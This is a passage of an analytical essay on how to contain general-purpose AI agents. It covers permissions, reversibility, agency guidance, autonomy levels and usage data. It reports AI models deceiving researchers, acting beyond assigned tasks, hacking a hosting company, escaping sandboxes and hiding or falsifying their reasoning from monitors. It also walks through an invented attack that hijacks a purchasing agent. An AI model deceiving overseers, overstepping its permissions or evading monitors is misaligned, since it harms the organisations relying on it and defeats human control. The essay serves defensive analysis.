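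Gwern grants that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about correlated failures, in which the same fault appears in many places at once, could slow the adoption of agents. How much they slow it depends on who pays for accidents. In an invented example, a general agent does a job for $10 and causes a serious accident once in 10,000 jobs, while a set of limited services costs $14 and causes one in 50,000. Including accidents, the limited services are cheaper if a serious accident costs more than $50,000. But a company that pays only a tenth of the damage will prefer the general agent unless an accident costs more than $500,000. Aguirre's liability rules would make companies pay for more of the damage, so the rules could do more for limited systems than another improvement in the technology.

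### When many services behave like one agent

A retailer might link services for forecasting, pricing, purchasing and advertising, and add a coordinator that continually adjusts them to raise profits. Although each service does a bounded task, the combined system runs indefinitely. It may borrow more, press suppliers for better terms and resist interruptions that reduce sales, even if nobody built a component to do these things. Readers of Drexler's report soon asked whether the coordinator of a superintelligent set of services would differ from a general agent.

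Drexler replies that a group of systems with different tasks need not pursue any single goal, even if each of them behaves like a rational agent. Developers can also make collusion difficult by having some systems propose plans while others compete to find faults in them, and by varying what each system knows. But Drexler lists the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour as a subject for further study, and accepts that whole organisations may drift towards gathering resources and protecting themselves.

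This reply works well for the bridge, where the job ends and the council chooses, but less well for the retailer, because the owner wants a system that pursues profit indefinitely. There, somebody has to limit the coordinator as well as each service, for example with a fixed budget and a plan that expires every week unless a manager renews it.

### What language models changed

Drexler expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Instead, general language models became the base of most AI products, and the same model may translate, write code and answer medical questions. Training a model to predict text taught it subjects as different as chemistry and ancient Greek, though not physical skills such as playing tennis.

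When Drexler reviewed the report in 2023, he thought language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that packing so many abilities into one system would be too complex. He thought general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed, and that people would probably build them. He also found it worrying that a model able to imitate many kinds of people could readily act out a dangerous agent.

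He stood by the recommendation. He still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent was worth more than an equally capable group of agents with focused tasks. He added that general models make specialisation easier, since developers can adapt one to a job with some extra training or good instructions.

A system with a limited job can be safer either because it lacks other abilities or because someone has restricted their use. A translation program of the kind Drexler described in 2019 could do nothing except translate. A refund assistant built on a general model can probably also write malware and draft legal threats. Only its instructions and the tools it was given limit it to refunds. If it misreads those instructions, or an outsider gets round them, it still has those other abilities.

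### Making a general model narrow

Developers could try to remove the abilities that a job does not need. Instructing or training a system to refuse requests leaves those abilities in place, and people are good at getting round the refusals. In one large competition in 2025, participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems.

"Machine unlearning" goes further by giving a finished model extra training that suppresses what it knows about a dangerous subject. This usually also impairs some harmless uses of the same knowledge. So far, the suppression has been easy to undo. Even the best methods designed to resist tampering fail after several hundred steps of further training aimed at restoring the knowledge, which is very little training.

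Filtering works better, because the model never learns the material. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological hazards from a model's training data. The resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to learning the dangerous abilities through later training as models given the usual treatments after training. But filtering experiments are slow and expensive because they involve training a model from scratch. Filters also make mistakes, and researchers do not yet know which kinds of ability filtering can remove.

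Resistance to retraining matters most for models that anyone can download and modify, and less for a company that uses a model through its developer's servers. For such a company, the bigger limitation is that these methods remove knowledge of a subject, while most accidents at work involve ordinary skills. Removing a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses does not stop it from paying the wrong supplier. Removing its ability to write code or persuasive emails would be much harder, because those skills depend on the same general language ability that makes it useful. An agent with a web browser may also look up whatever its developers filtered out.

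For most organisations, giving an AI system a limited job means limiting its tools and permissions. They can also use a less capable model when the work is easy. Both measures are cheap, but they work only as long as nobody widens the permissions for convenience.

### How to tell whether limited systems can compete

A fair test would give the same large job, such as a company's purchasing for a year, to one general agent with broad permissions and to a chain of limited services. Both should use the same underlying model and have the same budget, or the result would mostly reflect which side had the better model. The testers would record the cost, the delays, the work completed and the irreversible mistakes. Limited services would be the better choice if the accidents they avoided were worth more than the extra cost of handovers and human decisions. If they lost so much context at each handover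 that staff kept granting them wider access to get the work done, that would be strong evidence against them.

Specialised models need to be tested separately against general models trained with the same amount of computation. If the specialised models cannot outperform general ones in their own field, developers will have little commercial reason to build them, and limits on what agents can do will have to come from permissions or the law.

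Companies' behaviour would also be evidence, for example what a firm with several limited agents does when it gets access to a much better model. Keeping the agents separate would suggest that Drexler's recommendation holds up in practice, while merging them into one agent with all their permissions would support Gwern's prediction. Drexler's forecast that leaders will keep strategic decisions could also be tested by counting how often leaders reject the first option an AI system offers them.

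## The case for general agents whose failures are contained

A company that merges several limited agents into one general agent removes the handovers between them, but it also creates a single system that can do damage across the whole business. Supporters of containment accept general agents as long as the company plans for them to fail by working out, for each permission, how much harm the agent could do before anyone noticed and how much of that harm people could undo. For example, an agent that sometimes ruins documents is tolerable if it edits only copies. This approach challenges the second step in the argument for near-total competence, which assumes that some mistakes will be severe and permanent.

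Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues set out an early version of this approach in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), an OpenAI white paper. They imagined a shopping agent whose user wants to bake a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys a plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. A better model would have avoided this, but so would requiring the user to approve purchases, or an airline that asks for a person's consent. Their proposals included time-outs, after which an agent stops until a person reauthorises it, and a ledger of everything the agent has done. They also suggested that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to undo than actions people approve in advance. They did not cover how to stop outsiders from hijacking agents, although they expected this to be a significant problem.

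### What six cyber agencies advise

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, treats hijacking as a central concern. The agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency until security practices and standards mature. They say organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use agents only for low-risk tasks. They also suggest checking whether a repetitive task is worth doing before automating it.

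They sort the risks into five classes. Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than it needs, such as a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings. Design and configuration risks come from how people set the system up, for example if it checks permissions only at start-up. Behaviour risks arise when an agent does something its developers did not intend. An agent told to maximise a server's uptime might turn off security updates because they require restarts. Structural risks come from the connections among agents and tools, as when one agent invents a fact and the next accepts it. Accountability risks arise when nobody can trace a mistake to its source, for example when several agents contributed to an incorrect payment.

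A more competent model would mainly reduce the behaviour risks and some of the structural ones, but it would do little about the risk from a password that gives access to too many systems.

### An attack on a purchasing agent

The agencies illustrate privilege risks with an invented case:

1. An organisation sets up an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts.
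2. Staff review these permissions at launch and never again.
3. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent and trust whatever it tells them.
4. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and so gains the use of the agent's access.
5. The attacker sends carefully worded requests, and the agent changes contracts and approves payments. Security specialists call such an agent a "confused deputy", because someone without authority tricks it into using its own.
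6. The logs show a trusted agent doing its usual work, so the organisation is slow to notice.

Elsewhere in the guidance, the agencies recommend safeguards that could have broken this chain at every step:

| Step | Safeguard | What would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Broad access | Minimum permissions, with separate agents for separate functions | An attacker who reached the agent that writes to suppliers could not make payments |
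| 2. One review at launch | A fresh permission check for every request, and credentials that expire when the job ends | An old approval would no longer open anything |
| 3. Trust between agents | Agents prove their identity to one another, and the system checks important outputs against other sources | A false approval would be less likely to spread |
| 4. Compromised tool | A list of approved tools and versions that staff regularly verify, and isolation between systems | The agent could not load an unapproved version of the tool |
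| 5. Payments and contracts | Human approval for high-impact actions, and a check on who is asking | A person would see the new bank details before any money left |
| 6. Misleading logs | Independent monitors that compare the agent's reports with system records | Staff would have a better chance of noticing early |

The safeguards overlap deliberately, because each one will sometimes fail. If each of the first five had a 20% chance of failing to stop the attack, and they failed independently, the attack would succeed about once in 3,000 attempts. In practice, the failures may well have a common cause. For example, a manager might waive all five to meet a deadline, leaving only the monitors.

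### Least privilege and reversibility

This approach relies mainly on two older rules of computer security and engineering. One is *least privilege*, which gives a user or program only the permissions its task needs. An administrator can set permissions once for an ordinary program, because it does much the same thing every day. A general agent changes tasks, so its permissions have to change too. It might need to read one folder of invoices in the morning and make payments of up to $500 in the afternoon. Such an agent has a broad scope over a month but a small one at any moment, which is the main practical difference from a system built for one job.

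Containing an agent requires limits on both its file access and its network access. With an open internet connection, it can send out any file it can read, and if it can edit system files, it may be able to remove the limits on its connection.

*Reversibility* is whether people can undo an action's effects with acceptable effort and expense. Designers can often increase it with drafts, delayed payments and backups, but actions that depend on one another need extra care. If an agent merges two customer accounts and then updates the invoices, undoing only the merger leaves invoices for an account that no longer exists. Google has proposed "undo stacks", which bundle related actions so that people can reverse them together, though they can't recall an email that the agent has sent to the customer.

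### Ten principles, at different stages of maturity

A fuller list of safeguards came out of an international meeting in Singapore in May 2026. Scientists, AI companies and government bodies identified ten principles for managing the risks of agents:

| Principle | What it requires | State of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Only the access that the current task needs | Wide agreement, and working tools on major platforms |
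| Traceable identity | A way to tell which agent acted, and for whom | Cloud companies already offer it, but it is harder for agents that exist only briefly |
| Auditability | Tamper-evident records from which people can reconstruct events | Fairly mature, though records are harder to join up across several agents |
| Validated deployment | Tests and release criteria suited to the agent's autonomy and setting | Developing, because ordinary tests suit open-ended work badly |
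| Adversarial resilience | Ability to withstand, detect and recover from attacks | Developing, as new attacks can beat defences that passed earlier tests |
| Multi-agent stability | Protection against failures that arise when agents interact | Among the least mature |
| Runtime assurance | Checks that an agent still behaves as it did when someone approved it | Developing, with several approaches in use |
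| Interruptibility | A way to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent that it cannot tamper with | Wide agreement on stopping; methods for reversing are newer |
| Legibility | Explanations of an agent's decisions that people can follow | A common requirement, but a model's stated reasoning may not be its real reasoning |
| Human oversight | Human decisions at points chosen by risk and reversibility | Common, but approval fatigue weakens it |

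The most mature principles come from ordinary computer security, which has had decades to develop tools for passwords, permissions and logs. Interactions between agents are harder because each agent can pass its own tests and still contribute to a failure. For example, two companies' purchasing agents might keep reacting to each other's orders until both have bought far too much stock. To test for this, the companies would have to share information about their systems, which they may not want to do.

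The ten principles deal with agents that malfunction and agents that outsiders hijack or misuse. They don't cover an agent that works as built and competently pursues the wrong goal. Narrow permissions and a stop button would still help against such an agent, but it might look for ways around them, whereas a faulty agent would get around them only by accident.

### Treating a model like an insider

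*Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, by Microsoft's chief executive (Nadella, 2026), compares AI models to employees with access to important systems. Even an employee who isn't malicious can make a mistake or come under an attacker's control. Companies already manage this risk by giving each person an identity, limiting their access and logging what they do. Nadella wants companies to assume from the start that the model is compromised, and to let an authorised person stop it mid-task.

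He also insists that the controls sit outside the model. This follows a security principle from the 1970s, that a program must not be able to bypass or alter whatever enforces its permissions. External controls make his proposal more robust than Microsoft's draft code of conduct, which works only if the model follows it. Microsoft sells security software, so he is not a neutral judge of how much of it companies need, but that does not weaken the argument for external controls.

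The comparison with employees is less helpful when agents check one another. Companies often require two people to approve a large payment because two people seldom make the same mistake. If each misses 10% of fraudulent payments and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1%. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents trained on similar data may share blind spots and fall for the same malicious text. In the worst case, the second agent misses everything the first one missed, and 10% of fraudulent payments still get through. Nadella recommends using a variety of models, which should help, though probably less than having a second person check.

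Gekker and colleagues explain that existing access systems suit agents badly because companies designed them for people with stable roles, while an agent may exist only briefly and work across several organisations. The industry, government and civil society experts they consulted ranked better permission systems for agents third among the AI security priorities they considered. Gekker and colleagues disclose that some of them work for companies that could profit from the paper's recommendations.

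### How much time organisations have

Containment takes time to build. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives a reason to think there will be enough time. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which were transformative but took decades to spread. Electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. The gains came after factory owners had rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they organised, hired and trained workers.

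Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because developers cannot safely learn by trial and error there. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, whereas the game-playing program AlphaZero needed only hours of practice against itself. They also cite a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This shows why caution is sensible, but hospitals were using the tool before its weakness became clear, so it is poor evidence that caution prevails.

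They also point to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs, such as circuit breakers that pause trading when prices move too sharply. Circuit breakers are a good example of containment because they work however badly the trading programs behave.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and want to make it central, with alignment (the effort to make models pursue the goals people intend) as one defence among many. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, a hospital has to prepare for attackers who use them, however well its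 own agents behave.

Resilience costs money before anything has gone wrong. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor defend it as an alternative to emergency measures such as restrictions on what AI companies can release. They accept that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in it.

Recent evidence also counts against the idea that AI spreads slowly wherever the stakes are high. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, faster than people can guard against the risks. A reply titled *AI Is Not Normal Technology* raises a different objection. AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that doesn't mean AI will keep resembling earlier technologies.

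Agents also differ from electricity in how easy they are to connect. Rebuilding a factory for electric power took years and a great deal of money, while an employee can give an agent access to the company's email in a minute. Slow organisational change delays safeguards as well as most of the benefits of AI.

### Why permissions loosen

Access to many systems makes an agent both useful and dangerous. A purchasing agent that cannot read contracts, email suppliers or pay anyone is very safe, but it leaves the purchasing to someone else. Shavit and colleagues acknowledged this trade-off in 2023. A company that strictly followed the six agencies' advice would use its agents only for low-risk work and lose much of their value.

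Permissions also tend to accumulate, because somebody notices immediately when a missing permission stops an agent's work, but an unneeded one has no effect until something goes wrong. If an agent asks for extra access 30 times a day and each request takes four minutes, its manager spends two hours a day on requests and can get that time back by granting permanent access. If the manager grants one new permission a week and removes none, the agent has about 50 more after a year, although nobody decided to give it broad access.

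Huawei Cloud warns users of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, not to save time by granting permissions with a single click. Anthropic found that experienced users let its agents act without individual approval more often than new users did, but also interrupted them more often, so these users had not simply stopped paying attention.

### Temporary access, staged changes and separate backups

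One reply is to make access temporary by default. For each task, the agent receives a credential that expires when the task ends. Staff then have to act to extend access rather than to revoke it.

Temporary access can greatly reduce exposure. Suppose an agent works with 20 systems and does 40 tasks a day, each of which needs two systems for 15 minutes. Permanent access would total 480 system-hours a day, and temporary access only 20. An attacker who stole the agent's credentials at a random moment could reach all 20 systems with permanent access, but on average fewer than one with temporary access. Temporary access does not prevent mistakes within a task, such as paying the wrong supplier while the agent has permission to make payments. The rules for granting access must also be outside the agent's control, or it could obtain any access it asked for.

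Making changes in stages limits the damage from mistakes that the agent's permissions allow. An agent that updates 10,000 shop tills could start with 100 and wait a day, while separate software monitors errors and restores the old version if they rise. A fault that appears within a day would affect 1% of the tills. A fault that appears only when the shops close their monthly accounts would reach the other tills too, unless the company waited a month between stages.

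Backups help with mistakes that get past the other defences, as long as the agent can't reach the backups. Agents have already deleted companies' live data, and one that holds a password for both the live database and its backups could destroy both at once. Detecting mistakes quickly also matters. If an agent corrupts 200 records an hour and someone notices after two hours, staff have 400 records to repair. If no one notices for three weeks, they have about 100,000, and a company that keeps backups for only two weeks no longer has a clean copy.

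None of these measures can take back a leaked secret or recover money that a thief has already moved. The company still has to prevent such losses, either by denying the agent access or by requiring approval. This is far less demanding than requiring near-total competence, but someone has to identify the irreversible actions correctly, including indirect ones. Shavit and colleagues noted that an agent allowed to send emails could persuade a person to do what the agent itself is forbidden to do.

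The barriers also have to hold. Shavit and colleagues doubted that existing sandboxes, the isolated environments in which agents run, could reliably confine very capable agents. The recent escapes that Bengio describes suggest this doubt was justified. The six agencies recommend regularly testing whether agents can get around their safeguards. A company would need to repeat those tests whenever it switched to a more capable model, even if the agent's job and permissions stayed the same.

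## The case for widening an agent's scope step by step

When a company tests the barriers around an agent each time the model changes, it can also reconsider how much the agent may do. As a general rule, many developers would start an agent with a small scope, keep a record of its work, and extend its permissions as the record improves. A purchasing agent might spend its first month drafting orders for a person to send. If nearly all the drafts are right, it could send orders under $200 itself, then orders under $2,000, and later choose suppliers. On this view, a company can establish an agent's competence one piece at a time, so it never has to assume near-total competence.

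OpenAI has widened its agents' scope roughly in this way. Its *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) suggested asking the agent to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients. OpenAI had trained that agent to ask before making purchases and to refuse high-risk tasks such as banking, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's new agent is here to help you buy tuxedos*. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) then announced agents that a team shares and that keep working while everyone is away, within permissions the organisation sets.

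Dots, the personal agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026, go further because they can browse, send emails and make purchases on their own initiative, through whatever accounts the user connects. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) lists emails, logins and calendar events among the things that both Dots and their main rival, Meta's Muse, can access. At first, only people paying $100 a month could use Dots, and OpenAI says it worked with them to make the agents more reliable. On 2 December it opened Dots to $20 subscribers and to Europe, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*.

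The record was only one reason for that step. An OpenAI executive had said a month earlier that a wider release would need a breakthrough in computing efficiency, and the company attributes the timing to such a gain. The release also added users rather than gradually widening what each agent can reach, since a new subscriber can connect every account on the first day.

### Autonomy as a design choice

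Widening scope in steps works only if developers can set an agent's freedom separately from its ability. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that they can. Whereas Mitchell and colleagues rank systems by how much of a program the model controls, Feng and colleagues rank them by what is left for the user to do. Their example is an agent that helps to write a report on the use of generative AI in the United States:

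| Level | User's role | How the report gets written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user searches and reads; the agent suggests search terms and summarises pages on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent reads the literature while the user analyses data, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks which areas to explore; the user can comment but not take over |
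| 4 | Approver | The agent stops only when it needs something, such as a password or a decision to confirm |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report; the user can read its log or switch it off |

The model and its tools are the same in every row. Like IMDA, Feng and colleagues treat an agent's tools as separate from its autonomy, so a developer can change one without the other. For example, a developer could give an agent a payments tool but lower its autonomy to level 3 until it has used the tool for a while.

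They also propose "autonomy certificates". An outside body would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may run with a particular model, set of tools and environment. A change to any of these could invalidate the certificate. A developer that added a tool that can alter a database would have to apply again, although a minor update might get a quicker review. Few companies are likely to welcome this, but it follows from basing autonomy on a track record, since the record applies only to the system that produced it.

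The suggested test is less convincing. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and it counts as level 5 if its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. Otherwise a person gives it more and more help until it reaches the threshold. This measures how much help an agent needs. An agent that completes 95% of tasks alone would pass a 90% threshold even if one of its failures was deleting a customer database.

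A level describes what the design allows a user to do, and the user may do much less. Feng and colleagues worry about level 4 in particular, because an agent with its own goals could exploit bored users by gradually making riskier requests.

### How people supervise agents in practice

The best public evidence on how people use agents is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers use of its Claude models in late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic analysed 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) from software its customers built on Claude. It separately studied whole sessions of Claude Code, its own programming agent. Claude classified the records because privacy rules prevented staff from reading them.

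Most of the tool calls looked fairly safe. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a need for approval, and a person appeared to be involved in 73%. Only 0.8% (about 8,000 calls) appeared to be irreversible, the same share as in the calculation for the invented company. If people were involved in these at the same 73% rate, roughly 2,200 had nobody involved. The rate may well be higher for irreversible actions, but the averages don't show whether it is. Anthropic's manual checks also found that Claude sometimes saw a person's involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper bound. However, some customers probably review work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

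Claude also scored the calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Fetching patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. Trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy and only 2.2 for risk. The risk score seems low for something that can lose a lot of money, though Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. Few groups scored high on both. Anthropic believes many of the riskiest were security tests.

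People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. This may be because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and because a disproportionate share of complex tasks come from experienced users.

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose as users gained experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.

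On the most complex tasks, Claude paused for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It offered a choice of approaches in 35% of its pauses, asked for missing passwords or access in 12%, and sought approval before acting in 11%. An agent that stops when unsure reduces the burden on its supervisor. But Anthropic accepts that Claude may ask unnecessary questions and may not stop at the right moments. A count of pauses also omits the times Claude should have stopped but didn't.

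### Whether models could handle more freedom

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Half of all Claude Code turns last less than about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and they grew smoothly across model releases. If ability alone determined how long the agent worked, each release should have caused a jump. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

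Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. It adds that the two measures are not directly comparable, because METR's reflects how hard a task is for a person, while turn length is how long the agent runs. METR's estimate is also for a 50% success rate, so a user who won't leave an agent alone with such tasks isn't wasting its abilities.

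The claim is probably right for much programming, where a user can run the tests and throw away bad code. Newer models are also much more capable than the ones in the study. But software engineering made up nearly half the tool calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Anthropic points out that checking an agent's legal or medical work may take as much expertise as doing it. The data also come from one company, which earns more when customers give its agents more to do.

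### Earned trust or fading attention

Anthropic thinks experienced users have switched from approving every action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That would explain why automatic approval and interruptions rise together. Anthropic therefore advises governments not to require approval of every action, since that would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

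Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions up to April. People made around 70% of the decisions about what to do and left Claude 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Claude took about twelve actions per instruction for people who seemed expert in the task, and five for novices. When sessions ran into trouble, 15% of the experts' still ended in success confirmed by tests or other hard evidence, compared with 4% of the novices'. People who understand the work can apparently delegate more of it and still notice when it goes wrong.

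Other explanations fit the interruption figures equally well. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so part of the rise in automatic approval may only reflect people discovering the setting. Users who reach 750 sessions are also unusual, since the group excludes people who had a bad experience and left. The study followed accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 by mid-February was running about five sessions a day.

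An interruption doesn't always mean that the user caught a mistake. Users gave missing information or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If those shares hold for experienced users, they correct the agent or give it missing information in about 3% of turns. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even these users leave more than 90% of turns alone. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 turns contain a serious mistake. A user who interrupts 90 of those turns might stop 18 of the mistakes or only two, and the interruption rate would be 9% in both cases.

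Earned trust seems the likelier explanation for most programmers, because their work gives them quick feedback. It's much less safe to assume for someone whose Dot answers emails and buys things. Watching an agent also protects people only if they have time to step in. In Anthropic's two studies, a typical turn lasted 45 seconds and an average instruction led to about ten actions, which very roughly gives a watching user five seconds per action. That is enough time to stop a long code rewrite but not to recall a payment, so irreversible actions still need approval beforehand, however experienced the user is.

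### Whether a good record licenses new work

A clean record is good evidence about the kind of work it covers. If an agent has done *n* similar jobs without a mistake, and the jobs are independent, its true error rate *p* is unlikely to be higher than the rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Suppose a purchasing agent has completed 10,000 jobs without a mistake, of which 9,900 were routine reorders and 100 involved setting up a new supplier. Its error rate over all jobs is probably below 0.03%, but for new suppliers alone, the record shows only that it is probably below 3%. If the company lets the agent set up 5,000 new suppliers a year, as many as 150 could go wrong. The agent has never negotiated a lease, so its record gives no upper limit on its error rate there. Slutzky and colleagues found that safe behaviour carries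 over to new tasks less well than the ability to complete them, which is another reason not to count reorders towards permission to negotiate leases.

A careful company can deal with this by keeping a separate record for each kind of work and requiring approval until that record is long enough. Changes to the model are harder to handle. Dots ran on GPT-6 Astra at launch, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). In November, OpenAI began sending some of the agents' tasks to cheaper models. Some of the experience gained with the first subscribers therefore came from a different system from the one people paying $20 received in December. Under Feng and colleagues' scheme, the switch would have required a new certificate.

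Judging an agent by its record can also reward the wrong trait. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was supposed to be much better at working without help, in October, but held it back on 28 September. In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Saachi Jain, who heads OpenAI's safety systems, said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Persistence helps an agent finish more jobs, so a company that counted only finished jobs might have given GPT-6.1 Astra wider permissions because of the trait that made it unsafe.

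This approach depends on agents behaving the same way with more freedom as they did while people were building up their track record. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, gives reasons to doubt this for the most capable models. More than two dozen sources told Mills that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. The models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and the most advanced have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a false account of it to satisfy human monitors. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want companies to stop training new models.

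These are anonymous accounts without measurements, and they concern models that the public can't use. But if a model can recognise a test and change its behaviour in response, more tests of the same kind add little evidence. The 3/*n* calculation assumes that the next job is like the previous ones, and for such a model its first unsupervised job would be different.

### Whether companies narrow scope after failures

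Widening an agent's scope in steps is safe only if companies are also willing to step back. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is encouraging because the company gave up a planned release when the model failed to meet the standard OpenAI had set. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

OpenAI also reduced what its models could do and reach after an actual failure. In July, unreleased models hacked the hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, restricted internet access and extended monitoring to every internal use that involves tools, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage.

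OpenAI's products became more powerful over the same months. Its *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At this level, a model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards and released GPT-6 Astra that month. It released Dots on 29 September, less than a day after holding back GPT-6.1. One model's bad behaviour doesn't prove that another is unsafe, so releasing Dots was not necessarily reckless. But a company can tighten controls in its laboratory while letting its products do more, so a pause in research is poor evidence that customers' agents will lose any access.

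Some employees favour keeping the strongest models for internal use, which would be another way to narrow scope. The models would have no access to customers' accounts but would still be inside the laboratories. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and the Hugging Face attack supports this.

Competition makes stepping back harder because, as OpenAI argues, a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to rivals. OpenAI has proposed requiring all laboratories to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the first threshold or how to pass it. The evidence also comes almost entirely from one company's response to serious failures. When an ordinary firm's agent pays the wrong supplier, somebody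 will probably correct the payment and leave the agent's permissions unchanged.

### Evidence that would decide

Before relying on agents' records, a company could test whether those records predict safety in a new kind of work. It would let 50 agents with different records propose actions while people still made the decisions, and count the proposals that would have done serious harm. If the agents with the best records also made the fewest dangerous proposals, it would be reasonable to widen agents' scope based on those records. If the old records predicted nothing, agents would need a separate record for each new permission. The company would then have to keep checking some actions after people stopped approving them, in case the agents behaved differently.

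Planted mistakes would help to show whether experienced users trust an agent or have stopped paying attention. The agent could occasionally propose something wrong but harmless, such as writing to the wrong test folder, and the company could compare how often new and experienced users stop it. If experienced users caught as many planted mistakes with automatic approval as new users caught by approving each action, Anthropic's explanation would be right. If they caught far fewer, Anthropic's advice against compulsory approval would have been premature, at least for that kind of work.

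To show whether they narrow an agent's scope when something goes wrong, companies would need to log every permission they grant or remove, along with every failure and near miss. If they cut permissions after near misses and didn't restore them until somebody had fixed the cause, the log would be good evidence for the step-by-step approach.

Model developers can't supply most of this. Anthropic has no reliable way to join its customers' separate tool calls into sessions, and it doesn't see what happens to the work afterwards. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* got closer by linking records of how long Claude Code worked, and how much people were involved, to what happened in the same teams' code projects. But the outcomes it measured were about productivity, and a study of safety would need to link the same records to mistakes that reached customers.

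## Does reliability rise with ability?

If agents became reliable simply by becoming more able, ordinary progress would eventually bring near-total competence. Companies could then deploy agents broadly and drop many of these checks. If reliability trails well behind ability, anyone who deploys agents broadly in the meantime needs some other protection. Reliability does currently trail ability, though some kinds are improving quickly, and nobody has measured the kind that matters most for irreversible actions.

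### Errors over many steps

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will finish only about 37% of 100-step jobs without a mistake. If *p* is the chance of getting a step right, then

P(no mistakes in *n* steps) = *p*ⁿ

and 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. To finish 99% of those jobs cleanly, the agent would have to get 99.99% of its steps right, which means making a hundred times fewer errors. On jobs of 1,000 steps, even that much better agent would finish only about 90% cleanly, so people can use up a gain in reliability just by assigning longer work.

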